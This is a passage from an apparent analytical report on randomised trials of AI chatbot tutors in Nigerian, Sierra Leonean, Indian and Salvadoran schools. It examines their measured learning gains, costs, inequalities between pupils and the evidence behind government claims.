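De Simone and colleagues recalculated the overall gain nine times, leaving out a different school each time. Eight of the nine results fall between 0.29 and 0.36 SD. Without the largest school, Idia College, the gain halves to 0.156 SD, with a plausible range from about zero to 0.32.

Without Idia College, which has about a third of the pupils, the estimated gain falls from 0.31 to 0.156 SD. The researchers attribute the drop to the smaller sample and conclude that no single school drives the findings. But a smaller sample mostly makes an estimate less precise, and gives no particular reason for it to fall by half. For a third of the pupils to raise the average that much, the gain at Idia College must have been around 0.6 SD, roughly four times the gain elsewhere.

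Idia College may have run the sessions better. Drop-out could also be part of the explanation. At the other eight schools, about 320 programme pupils and 220 comparison pupils took the final test, while at Idia College about 102 programme pupils and 117 comparison pupils did. If weaker programme pupils there stayed away, the school's measured gain would be too high.

### Thirteen extra hours of English

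The comparison pupils had only their normal lessons, while programme pupils had an average of 13 more hours of English, with teachers in the room. Like the trials of Rori and of Malawi's tablets, this one therefore measured the combined effect of extra time and software.

Pupils also had far more adult attention than in a normal class. The budget lists 55 tutors and monitors for 657 pupils, or one for every 12, although the count includes back-up staff. Thirteen hours of English with that many adults might have raised scores even without a chatbot.

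De Simone and colleagues think extra time explains little, because human tutoring usually has small effects unless it is one-to-one or in small groups. This is a fair point, but it relies on other studies. Members of the team write in the World Bank's *Addressing the learning crisis with generative AI* that they can't separate the chatbot's effect from the effects of the lesson guides, the teachers and pupils' work in pairs. A third group that spent the same afternoons with the same teachers and printed exercises would have shown how much the chatbot added to the extra time and teaching. The researchers suggest that the next trial include a group tutored one-to-one by teachers.

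The trial probably underestimated the gain. Teachers were sometimes unwilling to turn away comparison pupils who came to the early sessions, and programme pupils could pass on what they had learned to classmates. Many pupils also had trouble setting up accounts in the first weeks.

### Who gained most

De Simone and colleagues looked for differences by gender, earlier exam score and home background. The home background index combines computers and phones, an internet connection, a place to study and the parents' education. The table shows their estimates converted to gains on the whole test for different kinds of pupil. "Higher" and "lower" mean one standard deviation above or below the average.

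| Pupils | Estimated gain (SD) |
|---|---|
| Girls | 0.38 |
| Boys | −0.04 |
| Higher earlier exam score | 0.46 |
| Lower earlier exam score | 0.16 |
| Better-off home | 0.47 |
| Poorer home | 0.14 |

Girls made up almost four-fifths of the pupils tested. They gained a lot and boys apparently gained nothing, though with so few boys the trial can't rule out a gain of up to 0.3 SD for them. The researchers urge caution about this result because one school took only girls and had done worse than the others before the programme. Anything that made that school's sessions unusually good or bad would look like a difference between girls and boys. The researchers don't say whether the girls' school was also the largest school, which strongly affected the overall result.

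Girls also attended almost two fewer sessions than boys, but this gap disappears when girls are compared with boys at the same school. In the talk, Barron suggested that girls may have felt freer to ask a chatbot questions they would be ashamed to ask a teacher. The team has not yet interviewed pupils to find out.

The differences by home background and earlier score are a greater concern for anyone who hopes AI tutors will help pupils catch up. Pupils from better-off homes gained about three times as much as those from poorer homes, and stronger pupils gained about three times as much as weaker ones. Most pupils at every level gained something, but the gaps widened. *Some better news for AI tutors as a substitute for human tutors* (2025), an economics blog post that is otherwise enthusiastic about the trial, makes the same point about inequality.

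By contrast, J-PAL's *AI for social good* reports that older adaptive tutoring software produced consistent gains, particularly for lower-performing pupils, when schools used it alongside normal teaching. Such software gives struggling pupils easier exercises. In Edo, the prompts to Copilot covered topics at the level of the official curriculum, and pupils had to say for themselves what they didn't understand. That is harder for weaker pupils, who also have to read the replies in English.

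Another explanation, from De Simone and colleagues, is that pupils from poorer homes were often using a computer for the first time. In the early sessions pupils had to create email and Copilot accounts and learn to type. The researchers found no sign of higher scores among pupils who attended only the first few sessions, and scores began to rise after four or five. A pupil new to computers who attended nine sessions might therefore have spent half of them getting used to the machine, while one with a computer at home could start on English almost at once.

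This fits the evidence, but that evidence is mostly anecdotal. The index of home background already includes having a computer at home, so the researchers could check whether that item alone explains the gap. The home background estimate also uses the whole test, which includes questions on AI and digital skills, so pupils with a computer and internet at home might have gained more on those questions but no more than other pupils in English.

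Missed sessions explain very little of the gap. A pupil from a better-off home attended about a third of a session more than an average pupil, and each session was worth about 0.03 SD. Attendance therefore accounts for about 0.01 SD of the roughly 0.16 SD difference in gains. Better attendance by poorer pupils would do little to close the gap unless they also got more out of each session.

If unfamiliarity with computers is the cause, schools could deal with it cheaply by teaching typing and setting up accounts before the tutoring starts. De Simone and colleagues recommend that schools teach digital skills early in the curriculum. Sessions could also start with a short diagnostic test for each pupil, as they do with Rori and Arapai, instead of one message for the whole class.

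### From six weeks to a school year

De Simone and colleagues project that a pupil who attended every session for a 36-week school year would gain about 2.2 standard deviations (SD). They project 1.55 SD at the pilot's attendance rate and 1.2 SD at 50% attendance. For comparison, an after-school programme in India that used the adaptive software Mindspark raised scores by 0.37 SD in mathematics and 0.23 SD in Hindi in four and a half months.

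Two sessions a week for 36 weeks makes 72 sessions, and at 0.031 SD each they add up to 2.23 SD. The 0.031 figure is essentially the average gain divided by the average number of sessions attended. The projection is therefore the six-week result multiplied by about seven.

The projection is correct only if pupils learn as much in the sixtieth session as in the sixth. The researchers defend this assumption with their attendance records, in which scores rise steadily with each extra session, without levelling off. But no pupil attended more than twelve sessions, so the records can't show what happens after that. The pupils who came most often had chosen to, and they had better earlier marks on average.

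The projection is also based on the whole test, which includes questions about AI, and pupils would run out of new things to learn about AI long before the end of the year. Using the estimate for English alone, 0.025 SD a session, a pupil with perfect attendance would gain 1.8 SD over the year. Even the lowest projection, 1.2 SD, is twelve times the median effect of an education programme. The World Bank would have to run the programme for a year to measure the actual gain, and a ministry should not base its budget on any of these figures.

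### What 48 dollars pays for

The pilot cost 31,669 dollars, or about 48 dollars for each of the 657 pupils with a place. The table groups the budget items.

| Item | Cost per pupil |
|---|---|
| Writing the lesson guides and other content | $15 |
| Training the teachers | $8 |
| Benefits for pupils | $7 |
| Computers and other equipment | $6 |
| Travel, publicity and management | $5 |
| Internet data and teaching support | $4 |
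| Teachers' stipends and transport | $3 |
| Electricity | not counted |
| Classrooms and other school buildings | not counted |

The cost figure includes internet data but only part of the cost of the computers. The researchers counted the wear on the equipment during the six weeks instead of its full price. This is normal accounting, and their full-year estimate of 124 dollars per pupil includes about 16 dollars for equipment. But the method assumes that somebody uses the machines for the rest of the year, and it does not show the size of the first payment. At an assumed 250 dollars each, 200 new laptops would cost 50,000 dollars, more than the whole pilot cost.

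The 48 dollars leaves out electricity, but this adds little if the school has a supply or a generator. Fifteen desktop computers draw perhaps 1.5 kilowatts, and a small generator would burn about a litre and a half of petrol to run them for one session. At a dollar a litre, that is 5 cents per pupil, or 60 cents for the course. Laptops use less electricity and keep running through a short power cut, so only the router would need a battery. The 48 dollars also leaves out the larger cost of wiring a school that has no power and finding it a room.

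A gain of 0.24 SD is equivalent to 0.3 of a learning-adjusted year of schooling, so 100 dollars buys about 0.6 of a year. The same money spent on phone tutoring with human tutors buys about 3.6 years. De Simone and colleagues also give a higher figure of 1.9 years for Edo, but it assumes that pupils keep the whole gain and benefit from it again in each of their three remaining years at school.

A second round would be cheaper because the lesson guides already exist. The variable cost in the budget is 27 dollars per pupil, and at that cost 100 dollars would buy about 1.1 learning-adjusted years. Elsewhere in the paper the researchers give a marginal cost of 9 dollars, at which 100 dollars would buy more than three, but they don't explain the difference. A state that still has to train teachers and feed pupils would probably pay closer to 27 dollars.

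They also estimate that every dollar spent returns 161 to 260 dollars in higher wages. This assumes that better English raises pay by 14%, a figure based on wages in Kenya. It also assumes that the effect of six weeks' tutoring lasts for a 40-year working life, although the trial measured pupils for one day after it ended.

### Nigeria since the pilot

The Edo programme does not appear to have expanded state-wide by late 2026, and no second trial seems to have started. The state has a different education commissioner from the one who supported the pilot. In August 2026 its education ministry began a course in digital tools and modern teaching methods for vocational and technical teachers, who are to pass on what they learn, according to The Nigerian Observer's *Edo trains teachers on digital innovation, AI, modern teaching methods* (2026). The course does not provide pupils with a tutor.

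Other Nigerian projects have also focused on teachers or on lessons about AI. In Oyo state, fifty teachers from Government College Ibadan completed a course on AI (Babalola, 2026, *Oyo trains 50 public school teachers on artificial intelligence*). In Lagos, the payments company Hydrogen worked with the state's education ministry on a short programme to help teachers and pupils use AI, according to the company's account in This Day's *Nigeria* (2026). Experience AI, which teaches secondary pupils about AI safety and careers in the digital economy, planned to reach thousands more teachers in 2026, according to Techpoint Africa's *Experience AI Announces 2026 Rollout to Deepen AI Education*.

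The nearest thing to tutoring is Mama Maths, an AI tool that the organisation QEDA has given to teachers to help them address gaps in pupils' maths, according to This Day's *QEDA Deploys AI ‘Mama Maths’ to Help Teachers Tackle Pupils’ Maths Gaps* (2026). Like theTeacher.AI in Sierra Leone, it needs far fewer devices than a computer lab does.

The conditions that limited the pilot to nine schools persist. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft named weak electricity supply, internet access and digital skills as major barriers to AI use in Nigeria and much of Africa, according to Ojuokaiye in *Nigeria’s AI Usage Trails Global Average, Raises Fresh Concerns Over Infrastructure Gap*.

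Members of the World Bank team have looked at ways to do without the lab. In *People-centred AI in education*, Barron recommends mobile phones where schools have few computers or unreliable Wi-Fi, and gives Ghana as an example. De Simone said in the February 2025 talk that an offline model would have been a great advantage in Benin City, where the connection was very unstable, but that small models were not yet accurate enough to tutor. The small models now available to Arapai's developers are considerably better. Nobody has yet compared one with an online chatbot in the same schools, so it isn't known how much accuracy a school would give up for lessons that continue when the internet fails.

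## Sierra Leone: Gemini in mathematics lessons, with equipment supplied

Only about a third of secondary schools in Sierra Leone had electricity in 2020. In late 2025 Google and Fab AI, the developer of theTeacher.AI, tested Google's chatbot, Gemini, there during ordinary mathematics lessons, rather than in extra sessions after school as in Edo. Their technical report, *Teaching with Gemini*, covers 12 government-supported junior secondary schools in Port Loko District. The researchers randomly chose half of 48 classes in Grades 7 and 8 to use Gemini. At least one of the two tests was taken by 1,763 pupils aged 13 or over.

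### A lesson in pairs

Pupils used Guided Learning, a Gemini setting that breaks a problem into steps and asks a question at each step instead of giving the answer. The researchers locked pupils' accounts to this setting. Teachers were to use it in two of the four weekly mathematics lessons for eight weeks, a total of 12 hours. The comparison classes had four ordinary lessons a week.

Before a Gemini lesson, the teacher set an objective, wrote the opening message for pupils to type and prepared question starters for the chalkboard. The message could mention the pupils' grade and that they lived in Sierra Leone, so that the replies would suit them better. After a short introduction, pupils worked in pairs on a tablet or desktop computer. One typed while the other took notes, and they swapped roles in the next lesson. The class then discussed the work and the teacher summed up.

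Teachers had a single day of training, including those who taught only comparison classes. Many taught classes of both kinds.

Pupils and Gemini exchanged 113,344 messages in 7,421 conversations. That is about 17 conversations per pair, close to the 16 planned lessons, so most sessions probably went ahead. But pairs sent only seven or eight messages per conversation on average, perhaps because typing and reading took them a long time.

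### Devices, power and a monitor in every school

The project evidently supplied the tablets and arranged the internet, since Google and Fab AI refer to "trial devices" and teachers asked them for more tablets and a better connection. Google and Fab AI do not say who bought the tablets, who paid for the internet or where the electricity came from. The desktop computers may have belonged to the schools. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, and the Gates Foundation supported the trial, according to *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026), Google's public account of the results.

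The project also supplied a monitor for each of the 12 schools, stationed there by EducAid for the whole trial. According to Imagine Worldwide, EducAid already runs onecourse tablets at 51 sites in Port Loko. The monitors charged the devices before lessons, handed them out and fixed technical faults. They also collected consent forms and recorded cancelled lessons and absent teachers. They normally stayed outside the classroom unless something went wrong.

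The researchers allowed only pupils aged 13 or over to use Gemini and planned to move younger ones to another mathematics class during those lessons. Where a school had no room to do this, they left classes with many under-13s out of the trial, which probably excluded more Grade 7 classes than Grade 8 classes.

### What pupils gained

Pupils in the Gemini classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more than those in the comparison classes. This intent-to-treat effect is more than twice the median for education programmes in poorer countries, but plausible values range from almost zero to almost half a standard deviation.

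| How the researchers estimated the gain | Pupils | Gain (SD) | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final scores only | 1,637 | 0.216 | −0.06 to 0.49 |
| Adjusted for starting scores | 1,423 | 0.258 | 0.03 to 0.49 |
| Adjusted for age and gender as well | 1,421 | 0.259 | 0.03 to 0.49 |
| Change from the first test to the last | 1,423 | 0.317 | 0.02 to 0.61 |

The unadjusted estimate, from final scores alone, could be due to chance. Fab AI's analysis plan for the trial, *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*, specifies the first two estimates in the table as joint main results. The report gives the unadjusted estimate only in its appendix, and Ghahramani quotes only the adjusted one.

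There is good reason to prefer the adjusted figure. By chance, the Gemini pupils started about 0.12 SD behind comparison pupils in the same school and grade, so comparing only final scores understates their progress. However, the unadjusted estimate includes 214 pupils who joined after the first test, so it better represents who was in class at the end. The two figures are close, and the gain is probably real.

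The size of the gain is less certain, partly because the trial was small. Fab AI planned to detect gains of 0.257 SD or more, but the scores were less precise than expected, so the trial could reliably detect only gains above about 0.32 SD. An adjusted estimate had to reach about 0.23 SD to be statistically significant. If the true gain were an ordinary 0.10 SD, a trial like this would produce a significant result about one time in eight, and that result would be more than twice the true gain. A larger trial might well find a smaller gain.

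Few pupils dropped out, a clear advantage over the Edo trial. Of the pupils who took the first test, about 93% of the Gemini group and 91% of the comparison group also took the last.

Ghahramani equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. Like the claim for Edo, this assumes very slow normal progress, here about 0.15 to 0.2 SD a year. Measured against the benchmark of 0.8 SD a year, the gain equals about four months. Even the lower estimate of normal progress may be too high for these schools, since the comparison pupils scored almost the same in December as at the start of the term.

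### Hours of use

Attendance records show that 69% of pupils in Gemini classes had at least 12 hours of Gemini lessons, and the average was about 15 hours. Google and Fab AI contrast this with voluntary educational software, which often reaches only about 5% of its intended users. The comparison is weak because the Gemini lessons were on the school timetable, with a teacher in the room and a monitor outside. Still, the attendance shows that schools can run such lessons regularly when someone keeps the equipment working.

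Use did not decline during the term. The average conversation grew from about 10 messages in the second week to 22 in the eighth, perhaps because pupils were typing faster. Nine weeks is too short to show whether teachers and pupils would stay interested for a year.

The Gemini lessons replaced ordinary ones, so pupils were not supposed to get extra mathematics, unlike pupils in the trials of Rori and Copilot. This makes the trial a better test than those two of whether lessons with a chatbot beat ordinary lessons. But some classes used Gemini for more than 24 hours, which is more than all the mathematics time scheduled for eight weeks. These classes may have had extra sessions, which could account for part of the gain.

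Google also reports a gain of 0.38 SD for pupils who completed the 12 hours, which Ghahramani converts into 1.8 to 2.5 years of progress. The researchers in effect divided the average gain by the share of pupils who reached 12 hours (0.258 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 0.37, before small adjustments), rather than comparing pupils who attended more with those who attended less. This assumes that a pupil with 11 hours gained nothing, so the figure is probably too high. Their estimate of 0.016 SD per hour similarly divides the average gain by the average number of hours, so it can't show whether a second term would add as much as the first.

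### Stronger pupils gained more

The estimated effect of Gemini rose by 0.195 SD for each standard deviation of starting mathematics skill, so it was smaller for weaker pupils. For a pupil with a starting score of zero, the estimated gain was 0.250 SD. This is also the estimate for an average pupil, because the average starting score was close to zero overall (0.086 in the comparison classes and −0.081 in the Gemini classes).

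For a pupil one standard deviation below average, the estimated gain is 0.250 − 0.195, or about 0.055 SD. The scale assumes a standard deviation of 1, but scores in this group had one of about 0.85. For a pupil 0.85 below average, the estimated gain is about 0.08 SD. Both estimates are too close to zero for the trial to show that such a pupil gained anything.

| Pupils | Estimated gain (SD) | Is the difference likely to be chance? |
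|---|---|---|
| Starting score one unit above average | 0.45 | No |
| Starting score one unit below average | 0.06 | |
| Grade 8 | 0.35 | No |
| Grade 7 | −0.08 | |
| Girls | 0.31 | Quite possibly |
| Boys | 0.23 | |

Pupils with higher starting scores gained more from Gemini. Pupils who started one unit apart finished about 0.38 SD apart in the Gemini classes, compared with about 0.19 SD in the comparison group. Stronger pupils also gained more from Copilot in Edo, which makes a chance result less likely. The finding is still exploratory, because the plan for Sierra Leone did not list starting mathematics skill among the subgroups to test.

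The planned comparison between grades shows a larger difference. The whole gain came from Grade 8, and Grade 7 pupils apparently did slightly worse with Gemini than without it. Only 16 of the classes were in Grade 7, too few to be confident of a loss, but there is no sign of a benefit for that grade.

The findings on skill and grade may be partly the same. Both grades took the same test, and Grade 8 pupils had already had an extra year of the same topics, so they probably started with higher scores. Google and Fab AI did not test skill and grade together. If grade explains the results, a ministry might simply start the lessons in Grade 8, but if skill does, the weakest pupils in Grade 8 would also need something different.

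Google and Fab AI suspect that motivation, digital literacy and reading explain why weaker pupils gained less. They did not measure the effect of motivation or digital literacy, but they found that pupils with better and worse English comprehension gained about the same. This counts against reading as the main cause, though pupils worked in pairs, so a good reader may have read the replies aloud to a partner.

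Pairing may have widened the gap. Nine teachers described putting a strong pupil with a weak one, and the stronger pupil could easily have done most of the thinking. Pupils in a class also began from the same opening message, whatever their level. One teacher said that some pupils did not know their times tables, and a lesson on ratios or algebra won't teach those unless the chatbot detects the problem. A short diagnostic test at the start would probably help here too.

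### Teachers on power, the network, time and reading

After the trial, the researchers held four online discussions with four or five teachers each. The table shows how many teachers mentioned each problem. Teachers who did not mention a problem may still have had it.

| Difficulty | Teachers |
|---|---|
| Pupils' weak reading and writing | 11 |
| Internet or power failures | 9 |
| Different questions or examples on different devices | 5 |
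| Too few devices for one each | 4 |
| Too little lesson time | 3 |
| Replies too long for pupils to read | 3 |
| Pupils using other apps or websites | 3 |
| Tablets stolen or damaged | 2 |

The teachers' main complaints about their schools' facilities were about internet and power. One said that the internet "normally goes off" unless the monitor stepped in. The monitors recorded cancelled lessons, but Google and Fab AI have not published the number of cancellations or outages, so it isn't clear how often a class lost its connection even with a monitor there to help.

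Weak reading slowed lessons. Pupils misspelled questions as they copied them from the board, and some could not follow the replies. In one class, pupils around the room called out "Mister, please come and help me here", and the teacher found it harder to keep order than in a normal lesson. Two teachers wanted Gemini to speak its replies, but with many tablets playing sound at once, pupils would need headphones. Another teacher saw Gemini explain indices in Krio, the country's most widely spoken language, after a pupil chose it. That could help pupils who speak Krio better than they read English.

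Teachers wanted more time because typing took up so much of each lesson. Two also said that Gemini lessons put them behind the school's schedule of topics, and a few had to steer pupils back when the chatbot moved on to something else. Three teachers preferred tablets, which are easy to carry, and three preferred a computer lab, partly because its equipment is harder to steal.

The teachers were generally enthusiastic. They said pupils rushed to class and pupils in the comparison classes wanted to join. Twelve described learning things themselves, such as new ways to explain fractions. Many also used Gemini to prepare lessons, although the researchers had told them not to use it outside the chosen mathematics lessons. Many of them also taught comparison classes, so pupils there may have benefited a little, which would make the measured gain smaller than the true gain.

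Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga (2025), who registered the trial, planned to test teachers' mathematics as well as pupils'. The teacher tests could have shown whether teachers had learned more, but the report gives no teacher scores.

### What it would cost, and schools without a monitor

Google and Fab AI report no costs. The pupils' gain equals about a third of a learning-adjusted year of schooling. Phone tutoring by human tutors yields about 3.6 such years per 100 dollars, so to match it the lessons would have to cost no more than 9 dollars per pupil for the term.

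The tablets and the monitor could use up most of that. On average each school had two Gemini classes, with about 73 pupils between them. If the classes took turns with 18 tablets that were 120 dollars each and lasted three years (nine terms), the tablets would cost about 3.30 dollars per pupil for the term. A monitor paid an assumed 150 dollars a month for two months would add 4.10 dollars per pupil. That would leave 1.60 dollars for internet, electricity, training and the use of Gemini.

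A larger programme could lower this cost. Two classes with two Gemini lessons each would use the tablets for only four lessons a week. If eight classes shared the tablets and the monitor, their combined cost would fall below 2 dollars per pupil. The monitor would also have less paperwork without a trial to run.

Every Gemini class had a monitor, so the trial gives no evidence on how the lessons would go if a ministry left the monitor out to save money. A third group of classes with tablets but no monitor would have shown how much the monitor mattered.

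Google and Fab AI gave teachers no further coaching after the training day, so that the trial would reflect realistic conditions. The teaching support was realistic, but few schools in Sierra Leone have someone whose job is to charge tablets and restore the internet. Monitors also recorded absences and whether each Gemini lesson took place, which may have made teachers more likely to turn up for those lessons.

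If half the Gemini lessons failed without a monitor and the gain shrank in proportion, it would fall to about 0.13 SD, still slightly above the median. Pupils would normally have an ordinary lesson instead, but they would lose more if the class spent twenty minutes waiting for the connection to return or if the teacher had prepared nothing else.

### A developer testing its own product

Google makes Gemini, helped to design the trial, and led the writing of the report. To limit bias, Oxford MeasurEd, a testing consultancy, wrote the mathematics tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. Half the questions covered topics from that term and the rest broader or earlier material, so the tests did not favour pupils who had practised one narrow skill. Laterite, a research company, collected the data. The researchers also registered the trial in September 2025, before the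 lessons began.

Fab AI led the evaluation, but it also develops AI tools for schools and works with Google on a series of these trials. Its staff co-wrote the study of theTeacher.AI by Björkegren and colleagues. Much of the evidence on AI in Sierra Leone's schools therefore comes from people with a stake in such tools.

Outsiders can't check the calculations. Fab AI promised in its plan that the researchers would publish their analysis code, but the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2026), updated in May, lists neither code nor data as available, even on request. The entry also states that drop-out was unrelated to whether pupils had Gemini, whereas the report shows a difference of about three percentage points that is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference is too small to change the result much, but independent researchers should be able to examine it, as they can for the Edo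 trial.

The researchers did disclose some unfavourable results, including the wider gap between strong and weak pupils. They also explained that they dropped a planned analysis of separate topics, such as algebra, because the test had too few questions on each.

Google has a commercial interest in the result, which Google Cloud uses to promote its AI models for education. On 3 November 2026 the company announced that it was bringing Guided Learning to Google Classroom, its service for setting and collecting schoolwork (company account: Phillips (2026), *Designing responsible AI for learning*). The launch covers every Google Classroom worldwide, according to Rojas (2026), *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide*. A school that gets the software this way still needs its own devices, power and internet, and someone to look after them.

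### Who reads pupils' conversations

Google and Fab AI recorded every conversation between pupils and Gemini. Software removed personal details before the analysis, and the researchers say the transcripts do not identify individual pupils. Because pupils shared devices, the researchers could not link conversations to test scores. This protects privacy, but it also means they can't tell from the trial which kinds of conversation helped pupils learn.

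Another Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, classified the transcripts. It placed 97.4% of messages in on-topic conversations. The Gemini tutor asked guiding questions in 76% of its messages and gave the solution outright in 2%. Google and Fab AI do not report checking these labels against human ratings. Over the whole trial, the model classed 91% of pupils' activity as building skills and 5% as seeking answers. The share seeking answers fell from 25% in the first week to 6% in the last.

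This shift is some evidence that pupils wanted to understand the mathematics, but it isn't the proof Ghahramani takes it to be. Teachers wrote the opening messages and may have got better at writing them, and the accounts allowed only the setting that avoids giving answers. The conversations show that the tool mostly behaved as Google intended. The evidence that pupils learned comes from the test scores.

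Parents gave consent, pupils and teachers agreed to take part, and an ethics committee in Sierra Leone approved the trial. Taking part had no effect on pupils' grades. Google and Fab AI do not say what pupils without consent did while their classmates used Gemini, how long Google will keep the transcripts, or whether it may use them to improve its products. A ministry buying such a tool would need the contract to answer these questions, since pupils can hardly opt out of half their mathematics lessons.

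### Trials in Lucknow

The Sierra Leone trial is one of a series. Google and Fab AI have also tested Guided Learning in mathematics lessons at seven schools run by City Montessori School, a private network in the Indian city of Lucknow. The pupils were in Grades 8 and 9, and the plan was again to use Gemini in about half the lessons for eight or nine weeks, according to the AEA RCT Registry. Google's *Powering India’s Next Generation with the Science of Learning* gives an early analysis. City Montessori School's *Prof. Geeta Gandhi Kingdon, Manager, CMS, at the AI for Learning Forum* describes how the network's manager presented the study at a forum organised by Google India.

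A much larger trial in the same network covers physics and chemistry. Khawar, Roman Munoz and Valdes Aspillaga (2026) registered it on 20 August 2026, four months after the Gemini lessons had begun and a month before they were due to end. Registering this late gives less protection against changes of plan than the Sierra Leone trial had. It covers 240 classes on 16 campuses and about 9,000 pupils in Grades 6 to 8. The Gemini lessons last 35 minutes and take place twice a week for 13 weeks, about 15 hours in total, the same as the average in Sierra Leone. The trial runs until February 2027.

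The trial has enough classes that the researchers expect to be able to detect a gain of about 0.14 SD. This time Fab AI plans to compare results by pupils' starting scores and by their familiarity with digital devices. If weaker pupils again gain less, the trial may show whether inexperience with digital devices is part of the reason. Pupils can take part from the age of 10, so the trial will also provide evidence on younger children than the one in Sierra Leone.

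Even among these schools, three of the larger campuses had too few devices and computer labs for the original design, so the researchers could give Gemini to only 40% of classes there instead of half. A good result in Lucknow would show that Guided Learning can work in science lessons at schools with computer labs, but would be little evidence about whether the tool would work at a school in Port Loko once the monitor and the tablets have gone.

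## El Salvador and Brazil: a national agreement and a trial before purchase

A government that wants an AI tool in every school has to choose a supplier, agree terms and find the money, and it can do this before or after anyone has tested the tool in its schools. In December 2025, El Salvador announced that it would bring Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to public schools nationwide. In 2019, the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo let economists test Letrus, an AI tool that marks essays, and bought it only after seeing the results.

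### What El Salvador and xAI announced

xAI (2025) undertook to bring Grok to more than 5,000 public schools and over a million pupils within two years. Grok was to be a tutor that follows the national curriculum and adapts to each pupil, with teachers as "collaborative partners". The company and the government would develop the system together and produce methods and data sets for use in other countries. President Nayib Bukele described El Salvador as "a testbed for innovation".

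The announcement gives no price and does not mention devices, electricity or internet. *Bukele anticipa “noticias fantásticas” sobre Grok en escuelas* (Martínez, 2026) reports that Jen Kha, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said in an August 2026 interview that El Salvador had put Grok in its schools for free. The firm has invested in xAI, so Kha may well know, but the remark does not specify how long Grok will stay free.

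The promised safeguards are also vague. xAI wrote of a focus on safety and "human-centered impact" but did not mention an age limit, a content filter or a rule on pupils' data. The vagueness worried critics because Grok had produced racist and pro-Nazi messages earlier in 2025, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's 'MechaHitler' Grok Backs El Salvador to Bring 'AI-Powered' Education* reports.

El Salvador has an AI law, whose principles include informed consent and collecting as little data as possible. The law set up a National Artificial Intelligence Agency to supervise AI, according to *El Salvador*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. In August 2026 the agency was operating but had no website, only Instagram and Facebook pages. The law also requires the state to encourage partnerships with private companies, so it both promotes and regulates agreements of this kind.

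### The laptops schools already had

El Salvador had bought many of the devices years earlier. In 2021 and 2022 the government bought 586,741 laptops and tablets with a loan of 214.7 million dollars from the Central American Bank for Economic Integration. That is about 366 dollars each, three times the price of the tablet in the earlier examples.

El Salvador Now's *Computers Failed to Curb Dropout Rates* (2026) describes an independent audit of the purchase. The auditors visited 60 schools and asked to see the devices, 99% of which had delivery records.

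| Devices in the 60 schools | Number |
|---|---|
| Total delivered | 3,554 |
| Seen by the auditors | 1,241 |
| Not seen: pupil has no enrolment record | 1,281 |
| Not seen: pupil had graduated | 652 |
| Not seen: pupil had dropped out | 158 |
| Not seen: pupil had moved up or been held back | 89 |
| Not seen: no explanation | 133 |

A teachers' union told the newspaper that "no enrolment record" means the pupil is not enrolled at any school. If so, 1,439 pupils, about 40% of the sample, had left school after getting a device. Poor record-keeping or emigration could explain some of these cases. The missing devices may still work, but they can't be used in class while they are in former pupils' homes.

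The ministry can't easily trace the devices because the delivery records at its distribution centres had no serial numbers. Uruguay's Plan Ceibal recorded serial numbers from the start. In 2021 the ministry also sealed the details of suppliers, prices and distribution for seven years, so until 2028 the public can't compare what the ministry paid with what other countries paid.

By December 2027, when xAI's two-year agreement ends, these devices will be five to seven years old. If they wear out at the same rate as Peru's laptops, about 6% a year, more than a quarter will have worn out by then. Replacing those at the original price would cost about $57 million.

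The number of schools with internet is harder to establish. The Salvadoran newspaper Diario La Página has stated that every public-school pupil and teacher has a laptop and internet access. But according to *El Salvador Expands Public School Internet Access* (2026), from the news site El Salvador in English, the European Union and the Inter-American Development Bank were still paying to connect schools in February 2026. Bukele later gave connectivity as one reason for choosing the pilot schools, which suggests that many others lacked a good connection.

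### Scores like Germany's

On 5 September 2026 Bukele announced that pupils in 171 pilot schools had reached the average scores of Germany and Sweden in reading, mathematics and science. The test was PISA for Schools, a version of the international PISA test for 15-year-olds that measures individual schools. The pilot had run for a little over a year, according to Minero (2026), *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel*.

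The claim is startling given the country's results in the main PISA test, published three days later. El Salvador scored 346 in mathematics in 2025, while Germany scored 475 in 2022. (El Salvador in English's *El Salvador’s Ministry of Education Presents PISA 2025 Results* (2026) swaps the mathematics and science scores, but its figures for the gains since 2022 fit only the order used here.) The OECD designed the scale with a standard deviation (SD) of 100 points, so the gap is about 1.3 SD. If the programme had closed that gap in little more than a year, its effect would be about thirteen times that of a typical education programme.

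The choice of schools probably explains much of the gap. The schools joined because they had adequate buildings, good connectivity, and staff and families who wanted the programme, according to Diario La Página's *Presidente Bukele aclara resultados de PISA for Schools* (2026). Such schools may well have scored above average beforehand. The 1,198 pupils tested also amount to only seven per school, so the result depends heavily on how each school picked them.

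Grok's part in the result is even less clear. The reform began with ten schools in 2024, well before the agreement with xAI (Estrategia & Negocios, *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje*, 2026). Pupils took the test about six months after the agreement. The schools also used tools from two other developers, Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs, and received teacher training, new materials and better equipment (El Salvador in English, *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education*, 2026).

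Bukele conceded most of this two days after the announcement. "We never claimed these results represent the national average," he wrote, and acknowledged that the choice of schools affected them. El Salvador in English (2026) reports that he also accepted that separating the effect of AI tutors from those of training or teacher attendance would take a different experimental design. But he argued that the government could reproduce these conditions elsewhere by installing internet, improving buildings and training teachers. This is reasonable for equipment, but the government can't make a school community want the programme.

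### One year on

By December 2026 half of xAI's two years had passed.

| | Announced in December 2025 | Reported in September and October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Schools | More than 5,000 | More than 1,000 |
| Pupils | More than a million | An aim of about 500,000 |
| Completion | December 2027 | All public schools by about March 2028 |
| AI tools | Grok | Grok and tools from two other developers |

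The 1,000 schools are those in the wider reform, and the published figures do not include how many of them use Grok or how often. To finish on time, the government must add about 4,000 schools in 18 months, or some 220 a month. *El Salvador Expands AI Education Program to More Than 1,000 Schools* (El Salvador in English, 2026) reports that Bukele expects new difficulties at that scale.

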